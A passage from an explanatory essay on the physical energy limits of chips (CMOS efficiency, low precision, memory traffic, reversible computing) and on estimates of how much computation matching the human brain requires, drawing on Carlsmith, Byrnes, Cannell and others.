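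Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in fifteen years, and the lower bound depends on a tenfold improvement that nobody has planned. The voltage could in theory fall to 0.036 V, but the transistor's "on" and "off" currents would then differ only about fourfold, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use all the energy saved. The formula omits leakage because it has become small. By the paper's figures, 80 billion older flat transistors would leak 520 watts, while the same number of good FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts.

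The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are 5.2e-17 J for the transistors and 5.5e-17 J for the wires, which together give about 9e15 FLOP/J. The published estimate comes from drawing random values from the ranges many times. Its geometric mean is lower, at 4.7e15 FLOP/J, because in most draws either the transistor energy or the wire energy is large and makes up most of the total.

The paper then converts this to 16-bit arithmetic. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so multiplying numbers four times as long takes 16 times as much energy, and the limit becomes 2.9e14 FLOP/J. This is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, and Ho and colleagues' summary gives the remaining possible improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. There is about a one-third chance that the true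 limit lies outside a range that wide.

The number of switches and wires per FLOP contributes most to the spread, since it ranges over a factor of 100 and multiplies both parts of the sum. It depends on how much circuitry a useful chip needs besides its multipliers, and so partly on how general the chip has to be. The voltage and the energy per switch contribute the next most.

The most optimistic wire length looks doubtful because it assumes a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, while imec's roadmap has the pitch staying at 42 nm from about 2030 to 2036 and falling only to 39 nm in 2038. The pessimistic values for wire length, capacitance and voltage are close to the 2022 industry roadmap's projections for 2037. With those three values and 300 switches per FLOP, the formula gives only about ten times the H100's efficiency. Most of the 200-fold gain would therefore have to come from circuits that need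 far fewer switches per FLOP, or from lower voltages and better wires than any roadmap yet includes.

When the paper appeared, GPU efficiency was doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain over the H100 would take about 21 years.

How much efficiency matters depends on where the chip runs. Efficiency determines what a battery-powered device can run at all. In a data centre, energy was a small part of the costs per chip, since Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. They also calculate that a year of the whole world's energy use would be enough for about 1e35 FLOP on chips at the efficiency limit, some ten billion times the computation that trained GPT-4.

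### Where the newest chips stand

NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its newest GPUs, called Rubin, and gives its total speed as 1.6e20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The 100 megawatts supply the whole site, so its efficiency is 1.6e12 FLOP/J, only slightly better than the H100's figure, which covers the chip alone. The site's power comes to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. If the GPU itself draws at least half of that, its efficiency is at most 3.2e12 FLOP/J, a little over twice the H100's. The model's central estimate would then leave room for a further 90- to 180-fold gain at 16 bits.

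At 4 bits, the same site reaches 1.4e21 FLOP/s in training, or 1.4e13 FLOP/J. So most of the recent progress has come from using numbers with fewer bits.

An earlier forecast was about speed rather than energy. In 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI, where Ho also worked, fitted a statistical model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* explains nearly all past progress with two variables, transistor size and the number of cores (small processing units). It assumes that transistors will stop shrinking at 0.7 nm at the latest, and that a core can't work with many fewer transistors than the lowest number used so far. The median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033. The paper forecast that GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

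Rubin does 1.3e14 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, which puts it within the predicted range shortly before the predicted period begins. Speeds have not levelled off yet, and the upper end of the range is almost eight times higher, so it's too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

The forecast has become less useful for AI, though, because it leaves out the dedicated matrix circuits that now do most of the computation. According to Wccftech, Rubin uses these circuits to reach 4e14 FLOP/s even on 32-bit numbers, and 4e15 on 16-bit numbers. The forecast also uses the name of the manufacturing process as a proxy for transistor size. Its median estimate is that transistors will stop shrinking in 2030, but imec expects the gate pitch that year to be 42 nm, sixty times the size that the forecast takes as the final limit. Epoch AI says that the model ignores 3D chips and any new kind of processor.

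### Lower precision

Computing with shorter numbers saves energy without any change to the transistors. Mark Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014) gives energy estimates for 45 nm chips. Engineers still use them as a reference, and Sze, an engineer at MIT, reproduces them in a slide on AI hardware. Multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2 picojoules (pJ), while multiplying two 32-bit integers took 3.1 pJ. This is close to the 16-fold difference expected if the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Shorter numbers save less energy in addition, which took 0.03 pJ for 8 bits and 0.1 pJ for 32.

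The saving gets smaller as the numbers get shorter. In NVIDIA's figures for the Rubin site, going from 16 bits to 8 makes training arithmetic 4.4 times faster for the same power, but going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles the speed.

The length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before a single bit is left. The running total also needs more bits than the numbers added to it, or small contributions would be lost. Google's second-generation AI chip, for example, multiplied 16-bit numbers but added up the products in 32 bits (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). One-bit weights would replace the multiplications with additions and subtractions, which would still use energy.

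Loss of accuracy may limit how few bits chips can use per number before the arithmetic itself does. A parameter with fewer bits holds less information, so a model may need more parameters to do the same job. Jouppi, who works on Google's chips, warns that "one mistake in a billion can make the news". He adds that engineers can redesign a model to tolerate shorter numbers, so the minimum number of bits varies between models.

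Gains from lower precision are easy to count twice. The 200-fold estimate compares 16-bit arithmetic today with 16-bit arithmetic at the limit. Comparing the H100 at 16 bits with the limit at 4 bits gives a factor of about 3,400, but the industry has already realized most of the gain from moving from 16 bits to 4.

### Specialised circuits

A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on overhead, such as working out the next instruction and moving numbers in and out of temporary storage. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, avoid much of this with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Numbers pass from each multiplier to its neighbour, so the chip uses every number it fetches more than a hundred times. Jouppi says this cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold. Markov mentions a 500-fold gain from special circuits for decoding video.

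AI chips have already had the largest of these gains. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would need. Some of the extra transistors let the chip handle several number formats and run different programs.

Simulating the arithmetic by itself suggests how much specialisation could achieve. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, designed a circuit for 8-bit arithmetic in a 5 nm process and simulated every gate. A multiplication with its addition took 0.246 pJ, or about 8e12 FLOP/J. The square rule puts the CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic at 1.2e15 FLOP/J, about 145 times higher. So even a chip that used energy only for this arithmetic would be far below the limit, and closing the gap would take better transistors, shorter wires, lower voltages or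 simpler arithmetic.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

All these estimates leave out the energy needed to fetch a model's weights from the separate memory chips (DRAM) that hold them. Sending a bit along a wire takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. A longer wire has a larger capacitance, so it takes more energy. Horowitz's figures, cited by Sze, show how much energy fetching data from memory takes.

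| Operation, 45 nm generation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 pJ |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 pJ |

Reading one 16-bit weight from DRAM takes 320 picojoules of energy, over 200 times the 1.5 picojoules needed to use it once in a calculation.

Newer processes have not closed the gap. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, compare Horowitz's figures with those for 7 nm chips in Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*. A 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, but reading 64 bits from ordinary DRAM stayed at 1,300 pJ. The improvement came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips right beside the processor and needs 250 to 450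 pJ for the same read. (Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes such memory.)

On a device with one user, Mistral Large 4 fetches 26 GB of 4-bit weights per token. Modern DRAM needs about 5 pJ per bit, according to Ho and colleagues, so the fetching alone takes about one joule per token, or 52 watts at 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take about 0.013 joules per token on the 8-bit circuit above, one eightieth as much, so making it 200 times more efficient would lower the combined energy use by about 1%.

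Data centres share each fetch of a model's weights among many conversations, but every conversation has its own KV cache to fetch. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate that when 16 people share a small model, each with a text of 16,000 tokens, the KV caches make up 30 of the 32 GB fetched at each step.

The same paper compares the energy a real chip uses with the energy the arithmetic needs. For Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the arithmetic needs 0.89 millijoules per token at that text length. An NVIDIA B300, a data-centre GPU of the generation before Rubin, used 994 millijoules per token with one user and 347 with sixteen. With one user, memory traffic explains only about a quarter of the time. The paper attributes most of the rest to software and to the many small steps that a general-purpose chip has to schedule.

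Both authors work for Exstill, a start-up designing a competing chip, and they chose a case that favors it, since a B300 is meant for far larger models and more users. They estimate that carefully tuned software would roughly halve the gap. Even so, a gap of several hundred times is larger than the 200-fold gain that the CMOS model allows for arithmetic, and closing it doesn't require new transistors.

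Memory's energy use also limits how much energy more efficient arithmetic can save. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that specialized circuits can be 10 to 1,000 times more efficient, but that memory uses more energy than the processor in most programs on ordinary processors. If memory uses more than half the energy, even arithmetic that used none would cut the total by less than half.

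### Models wired into silicon, and memory next to logic

The most radical way to avoid fetching the weights is to build them into the chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that a start-up called Taalas does this for a single model. The weights become part of the pattern of wires and transistors, so the chip doesn't have to load them. Multiplying by a fixed number also takes a simpler circuit than multiplying by an arbitrary one.

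But each new model needs a new chip, and developers replace their models every few months. Chip area also limits model size. Today's densest logic has about 300 million transistors per square millimetre. If each transistor could hold one bit, an 800-square-millimetre chip would fit 60 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for arithmetic. The KV cache also needs ordinary memory.

Hard-wiring makes more sense for a model that is already good enough for its job. It makes a model with fixed abilities cheap to run, but would do little for a company that wants to run whichever model is currently best.

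Exstill proposes a compromise in which the chip would fix the model's structure but not its weights, so the owner could load a retrained model of the same shape. All the weights and the KV caches would stay on the chip. In simulation, running Qwen3-1.7B on it takes 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, compared with several hundred times on the B300. With a model of about the same quality designed for the chip, the energy falls to 0.52 millijoules per token. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and it would hold a model several hundred times smaller than Mistral Large 4.

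On-chip memory saves so much energy because it's close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accessing DRAM takes about 100 times as much energy per byte as accessing on-chip memory. At that ratio, fetching Mistral Large 4's weights from on-chip memory would take about as much energy as the arithmetic. But the weights would fill more than a wafer of today's on-chip memory, and moving signals across that distance would take more energy.

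Engineers can also put the arithmetic inside the DRAM chips. UPMEM, a company that sells such memory, claimed that an operation on 64-bit numbers would take 170 pJ instead of 3,010. Lee and Bruck cite a later evaluation of the real hardware, in which some database operations used 11 to 20% less energy and others used 58% more.

Part of the reason may be that reading DRAM takes a lot of energy even from close by. The chip must activate a whole row of cells before it can read any of them. *Sangam* (2025), a design for running language models inside DRAM, still uses 80 to 95% of its energy to activate and read the memory. Shorter wires can't eliminate this energy use, so reducing it would require changing DRAM itself or using models that need fewer bits per token.

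### Reversible computing and other alternatives

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate destroys information because it turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 doesn't show which inputs produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. A computer built from such gates could in principle use less than kT ln 2 per operation, though it would have to store intermediate results or undo them step by step.

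The circuits would also have to stop wasting the energy they store. When a chip charges a capacitance C through a resistance R, raising the voltage gradually over a time t cuts the heat to about

CV² × RC/t,

provided that t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long gives off a tenth of the heat, and the circuit can then recover most of the stored energy for the next step. The price is speed, so a chip would need more transistors to do the same work per second. Transistors are no longer getting much cheaper, which makes this a worse bargain than it would once have been.

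In 2014 Markov was sceptical of reversible computing. Researchers had built superconducting reversible circuits that went below the Landauer limit, but only at temperatures near absolute zero, and the circuits did not seem to scale up. He also argued that reversible logic would save little energy in ordinary chips, because 30 to 60% of their energy goes into wires and the amplifiers along them. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, analogue, optical and in-memory computing from their estimate, so their limit does not apply to them.

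For other devices, the projected gains are much larger than those shown in the laboratory. *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025) describes a component that starts to conduct abruptly above a certain voltage. Based on laboratory measurements, finding the edges in an image with these components would take an estimated 245 microjoules, compared with 354 for an NVIDIA GPU from 2017 and 94 for an H100. The paper projects that improved devices would be over 10,000 times more energy-efficient than the H100, but this figure leaves out the energy for moving data.

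New devices must also be more efficient than CMOS could still become. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 0.001 to 0.1 pJ per multiplication and addition for technologies beyond digital CMOS. If CMOS reached the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would need about 0.007 pJ at 16 bits, which is well within that target range.

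Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, compares the two kinds of limit. It treats the 200-fold figure as about two orders of magnitude of progress within the present paradigm, and estimates that the Landauer limit is roughly six orders of magnitude away. It argues that an 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps. At the limit, one joule is enough for 3e20 erasures, which allows 3e19 FLOP/J, compared with about 1e13 today.

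The larger figure assumes that every erasure uses exactly kT ln 2 of energy, with nothing added for reliability. The margin of about 90 worked out above would lower the ceiling to about 3e17 FLOP/J, four and a half orders of magnitude above today's chips. The CMOS model gives roughly the same figure at 8 bits if every assumption about the transistors is as favourable as possible and the wires use no energy.

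## How much computing does the human brain suggest is enough?

Even very efficient chips can run a general-purpose AI only if they can do as much computation as it needs. Most estimates of that amount start with the human brain, because it is the one system that everyone agrees has general intelligence. The brain runs on about 20 watts. That comes to roughly 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, less energy than three bananas contain, according to IFLScience's *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*. An RTX 5090 at full power would use that much energy in about 40 minutes.

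The brain is a physical object, so some finite amount of computation must be enough to do what it does, though the minimum may be much smaller. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough for a new bridge, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

This argument depends on having the right software. A computer as powerful as a brain can't do anything clever without the right program, which may be very hard to create. AI developers look for it by training, which takes far more computing than running the result, as with Mistral Large 4.

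Comparing human learning with an AI training run shows how much depends on the software. The engineer Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP in its first 32 years. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1e25 FLOP. On these figures, GPT-4's training used at least as much arithmetic as a brain does in 32 years, but GPT-4 still could not do everything an adult can. Cannell suspects that part of the difference lies in memory traffic, which he estimates is ten to a thousand times greater for the brain than for GPT-4.

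### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The method he trusts most is to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it can release chemicals that make the other neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that whatever happens inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends out. A model can then leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The cost of the model depends on how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and how much arithmetic each arrival takes:

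synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total, FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

One FLOP is enough for simple models of what a spike does to the next neuron, such as adding the synapse's strength to a running total. The other two orders of magnitude allow for complications. Many earlier estimates came out higher partly because they used higher spike rates.

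Determining whether a neuron fires also takes computation. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for about 1e11 neurons again totals 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The upper end would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a detailed electrical model of a neuron that he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Carlsmith thinks it falls within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He reasons similarly about the brain's other signals, such as local electric fields and chemicals that act outside ordinary synapses. These may matter a great deal to how people think, but they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so modelling them should not add much to the total.

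He concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. About ten RTX 5090s can together perform 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. He calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

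Still, he finds the reasons for going below his range stronger than the reasons for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. The method may also inherently overestimate. Estimating a chip's capacity by modelling every transistor would give a figure far higher than the arithmetic the chip does, because even a 4-bit FLOP takes dozens of switches or more.

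The estimate covers arithmetic only. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy. He mentions a brain simulation that lacked the memory: storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

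### Checks from vision and from physics

Carlsmith also compared parts of the brain with programs that do a similar job. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a popular choice because its task is fairly well understood. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 1e9 calculations a second would reproduce it, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Scaling up to the whole brain by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use multiplies this by 1e3 to 1e6, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second.

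But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate motion and signal when an expected stimulus is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately seem to need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The networks may well use more arithmetic than necessary, since nobody designed them to minimize it.

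A comparison with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes send, gives a lower estimate. An efficient image classifier uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture, so it would need 1e10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise. If the visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling by neuron count gives 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, while the classifier sorts pictures into just 1,000 categories and makes mistakes that no person would.

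Physics gives an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3e-21 joules (the Landauer limit), so the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the limit is about 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that the true requirement is higher, though he doesn't think the argument is conclusive.

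The real figure is probably far below this ceiling. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects estimates of this kind to be much too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to pass a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes. Moving a bit erases nothing, so in principle it needs no energy.

Carlsmith's remaining method starts from how much information the brain's cells pass to each other, but it produced no figure he was willing to rely on.

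### Higher estimates

Most of the higher estimates include more of what happens inside a neuron. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. He gave this figure in a reply to Byrnes, who copied it into the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Dalrymple includes the chemistry of learning, and assumes that each small compartment of a neuron has about ten interacting variables that change about 100 times a second. He says his figure would be a lot lower for a brain that only had to think and never had to learn or remember. A general-purpose AI has to learn, so his estimate deserves attention even though it is far from Carlsmith's.

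Another approach is to train a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron. Carlsmith says that a 2020 model of this kind, by Beniaguev and colleagues, could imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron.

Dettmers reached almost the same total, 1.1e21, in 2015. The branches that collect a neuron's inputs can fire small spikes of their own, so he models every neuron as a convolutional network, the type of program used to recognise images, and follows its inputs over five time steps. Almost all the computation in his estimate happens in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where Purkinje cells have around 100,000 synapses each. He also assumes most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, at least fifty times Carlsmith's highest rate. He calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out proteins, genes and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

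Reaching 1e21 FLOP/s would take six of the 100-megawatt Rubin data centres described earlier, so the hardware needed depends heavily on whether the extra detail is necessary. Dettmers argues that brains use so much energy that evolution must have removed any waste. But evolution could only choose among things that cells can build. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have. If he is right, an AI would not need most of what Dettmers counts.

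The Metaculus forecast of 3e17 FLOP/s, the median of 108 forecasters, had much less reasoning behind it. Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number in the discussion below the question. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that he would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. Byrnes replies that a typical spike in the cortex gives off 10 to 100 billion times kT of heat. For Aguirre to be right, each spike would have to represent millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, and nothing known about neurons suggests that.

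### Simulating neurons or reimplementing what they do

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and uses low-end values for nearly every input. He prefers 1e14 synapses because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that rounded up several times. That calculation also counted thousands of synapses for every neuron, though only some types have that many. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1, and he allows one FLOP for each spike at a synapse. This gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, the gaming card he has in mind, does 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

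Byrnes then argues that even this estimate is too high, because the formula gives the computing needed to simulate neurons. Suppose you want to multiply two numbers on a laptop. You could have the processor multiply them, or have it simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more computing. Similarly, programmers who understood what the brain's circuits compute could program a chip to compute it directly. He guesses that this would reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 100, but admits he offers no justification for the number.

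In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly on a PC needed a 3-gigahertz processor, a thousand times faster. Other programmers had accepted small imperfections, and their versions ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. A program that simulated every transistor of much older games could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC of 2011.

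The ratio between the perfect version and the good-enough one is 120, which is close to Byrnes's factor of 100 only by coincidence. But the example does show that the computing power needed to copy a machine depends heavily on which details the copy must reproduce. Programmers could tell which parts of the console mattered because they could read its instructions and check whether a game still worked, which nobody can yet do with the brain.

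His headline figure doesn't depend on the factor of 100, though. Without it, his inputs still give at most 1e14 FLOP/s, so the factor is a margin in case those inputs are wrong. If each spike takes 100 FLOP, as in Carlsmith's high case, the margin would just about cover the difference.

People disagree about how efficient AI software will be compared with the brain's. Some expect it to be far more efficient, because evolution didn't select humans for writing code. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess better than any human. Christiano thinks it conceivable that something as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would beat people at science. Others expect AI to remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time, because evolution has built a lot of finely tuned machinery into the brain.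 Byrnes is skeptical of both views. He thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error, and that most proposed improvements on the brain's design are either worse or already in the brain.

Chess is weak evidence about general intelligence. Cannell says that a tiny program can predict everything that happens in a game of Go, so a large network has nothing more to learn, and the same is true of chess. A tiny program can't predict everything that happens in the world a scientist has to understand.

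Byrnes gives a 75% probability that a single PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough, allowing about three years of refinement after the method is widely known. He gives 85% to a weaker claim, that a single high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will run a human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

### How much the brain stores

A gaming PC also needs enough memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill 100 terabytes. Byrnes originally thought a brain's useful knowledge would fit in 10 GB, ten thousand times less.

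He bases this estimate on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that its 175 billion parameters would compress to about 100 GB, and that it holds a hundred times as much knowledge as any person about subjects such as grammar, celebrities and insects. A person would then hold about 1 GB of this knowledge. Around a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store it, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, he notes that a person would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate 10 GB, which he considers rather a lot.

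Byrnes suggests that the brain might use a thousand synapses to store one bit because synapses calculate as well as store. An image-recognition program can learn once how to detect an edge and apply the same parameters everywhere in a picture, but the visual cortex has to learn this separately for each small patch of the visual field. More generally, if a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it.

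A commenter objected that the GPT-3 comparison is circular, because it depends on a 2022 language model already having all the information that human-level language requires, and that amount is what's in dispute. Byrnes asked in reply what the missing hundreds or thousands of gigabytes could contain, given that small models already do a decent job of recognising speech, interpreting images and controlling robots. The commenter had no examples, but suspected that the brain needs a lot of capacity for reasons other than storing facts.

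Byrnes made two corrections in 2024. First, he raised the limit from 10 GB to 100 GB to account for people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, for example, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Efficiently compressed, their text would take up about 3 GB, but Peek had also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have stored more than the text itself.

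The second correction separates the information a brain has stored from the capacity it needs in order to learn. A language model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single word has enormous capacity but has stored almost no information. Byrnes now pictures the cortex as holding a small model of the world that the person believes, along with a vast number of hypotheses that are nearly all false but that the brain tracks in case evidence for them builds up. This would also explain why AI developers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. They can discard the failed hypotheses once training is over.

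An AI that keeps learning can't discard all its hypotheses. Byrnes considers continual learning essential for real general intelligence, so the capacity to hold them matters even for a finished system. He guesses that the hypotheses would come into play for fewer than 1% of spikes and that a compact version of what the AI believes would be enough for the rest, but nobody has written such an algorithm.

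Byrnes says neither correction changes his main beliefs much, because he had already left plenty of room for error. The first correction matters more than he allows for the hardware he chose. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so 10 GB fits on it and 100 GB does not. A PC could keep the rest in ordinary memory, but moving 100 GB to the card would take about a second and a half, even over the faster link in a current gaming PC, which carries 64 GB a second.

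### Cannell on arithmetic and bandwidth

Cannell read a draft of Byrnes's post, and Byrnes lowered his probabilities somewhat in response. They continued the argument in the comments. Cannell accepts 1e14 synaptic operations a second as the best middle estimate, but he objects that a gaming card can't do such operations at anything like its advertised speed.

The card reaches 1e14 FLOP/s or more only when it multiplies dense matrices, large tables in which nearly every entry matters. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that any neuron connects to only a few of those around it. A dense table of the connections would consist mostly of zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by them. Cannell puts the waste at a factor of ten or more in the cortex, which turns 1e14 synapses into 1e15 entries. The card would also have to go through the whole table about 100 times a second,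 whether or not the neurons had fired. So he arrives at

1e15 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s,

a thousand times what Byrnes allows. His later estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is ten times lower, at perhaps 1e16.

Byrnes never answers the figure of 1e17 directly. His closest response is to a computer engineer who multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8e16 operations a second. Byrnes argues that a chip doesn't need one virtual neuron for every real one. If the brain represents an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, a program could give the idea a serial number instead. A column of 100 neurons that work together might become a single function in the code, which a graphics card could compute in a few steps.

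Cannell's objection seems right about any program that copies the brain's wiring. It seems weaker against a program that does the same job with a smaller, denser network. Cannell believes that language models do this for part of the brain, computing much the same thing as its language areas. He also estimates that the two use about the same number of FLOP, within the uncertainty. If that held for the rest of the brain, the figure of 1e17 would be far too high. Byrnes himself can't rely too heavily on this argument, because he doubts that language models and the brain are so alike.

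Cannell also complains that the RTX 4090 has too little memory bandwidth. When the card runs a single mind thinking one thought at a time, it uses each weight only once per fetch, as it does when running a language model for one user. It then needs about one byte from memory for every operation, so 1e14 operations a second require 1e14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can fetch 1e12 bytes a second, so reaching that rate would take a hundred of them.

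Byrnes replies that the card would be fetching information, and there isn't that much of it. At 1e12 bytes a second, the card could read all 10 GB of a person's knowledge 100 times a second. People also don't seem to search their whole memory whenever they think. Most of what they know apparently goes unused until something prompts them to recall it. For example, you might notice that a painting resembles a silly drawing from school only when a friend mentions the drawing.

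With his corrected figure of 100 GB, the reading rate would fall to ten times a second, even if all the data fit on the card. That might still be enough if most memories are dormant. So the reply works if the AI can store its knowledge compactly and find the relevant part without reading the rest. Cannell disputes that it can do both with little computing power.

### Does compact storage cost extra computation?

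According to Cannell, the amount of information in a brain has little to do with how large an efficient circuit must be. Programmers can often use more storage to save computation, or more computation to save storage. In his example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but finding the colour of a single point means running the entire network. A lookup table takes up far more space but finds the colour in a few steps. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they save computation, and compressing its 100 trillion synapses into 10 GB would greatly increase the computation needed.

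Byrnes tests this against GPT-3. If GPT-3 is the compressed version and the brain the uncompressed one, the brain should do more thinking per FLOP. He assumes that the language areas take up a tenth of the cortex and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. At 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, one thought takes 3e12 FLOP. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, as in training, takes 3e11 FLOP, so by these figures GPT-3 is ten times more efficient.

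That overstates GPT-3's lead. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a forward pass takes 3.5e11 FLOP and the backward pass takes about twice that, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of three. Equating a thought with one pass through a language model is also very rough. But Cannell's own figures don't show the brain far ahead either. He answers that the brain's extra synapses help it learn more efficiently, since its language areas need about a thousand times less text than GPT-3 did. Byrnes calls this argument coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong.

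AI developers have since moved some way in the direction Cannell describes. Mixture-of-experts models use extra storage to save arithmetic, and Mistral Large 4 stores twenty times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. This trade-off weakens the case for a small gaming card in particular, because such cards can do a lot of arithmetic but have little memory. Nobody knows how steep the trade-off would be for general intelligence. The brain's ratio of synapses to stored bits doesn't settle the question, since the brain may need some of its synapses only because neurons are slow and unreliable.

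### Is the brain close to its energy limits?

Cannell also believes that the brain leaves little room for improvement in energy use. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell replies that Yudkowsky treats a synapse as a simple switch. Cannell sees it as an analogue device that multiplies and adds, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a bit.

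By Cannell's figures, the brain does 1e14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 1e-13 joules per operation. A million-fold improvement would leave 1e-19 joules per operation, about 35 times the Landauer limit. By the earlier estimate, a single reliable bit needs about 90 times the limit, so Cannell is right that no ordinary computer could do these operations a million times more efficiently than the brain.

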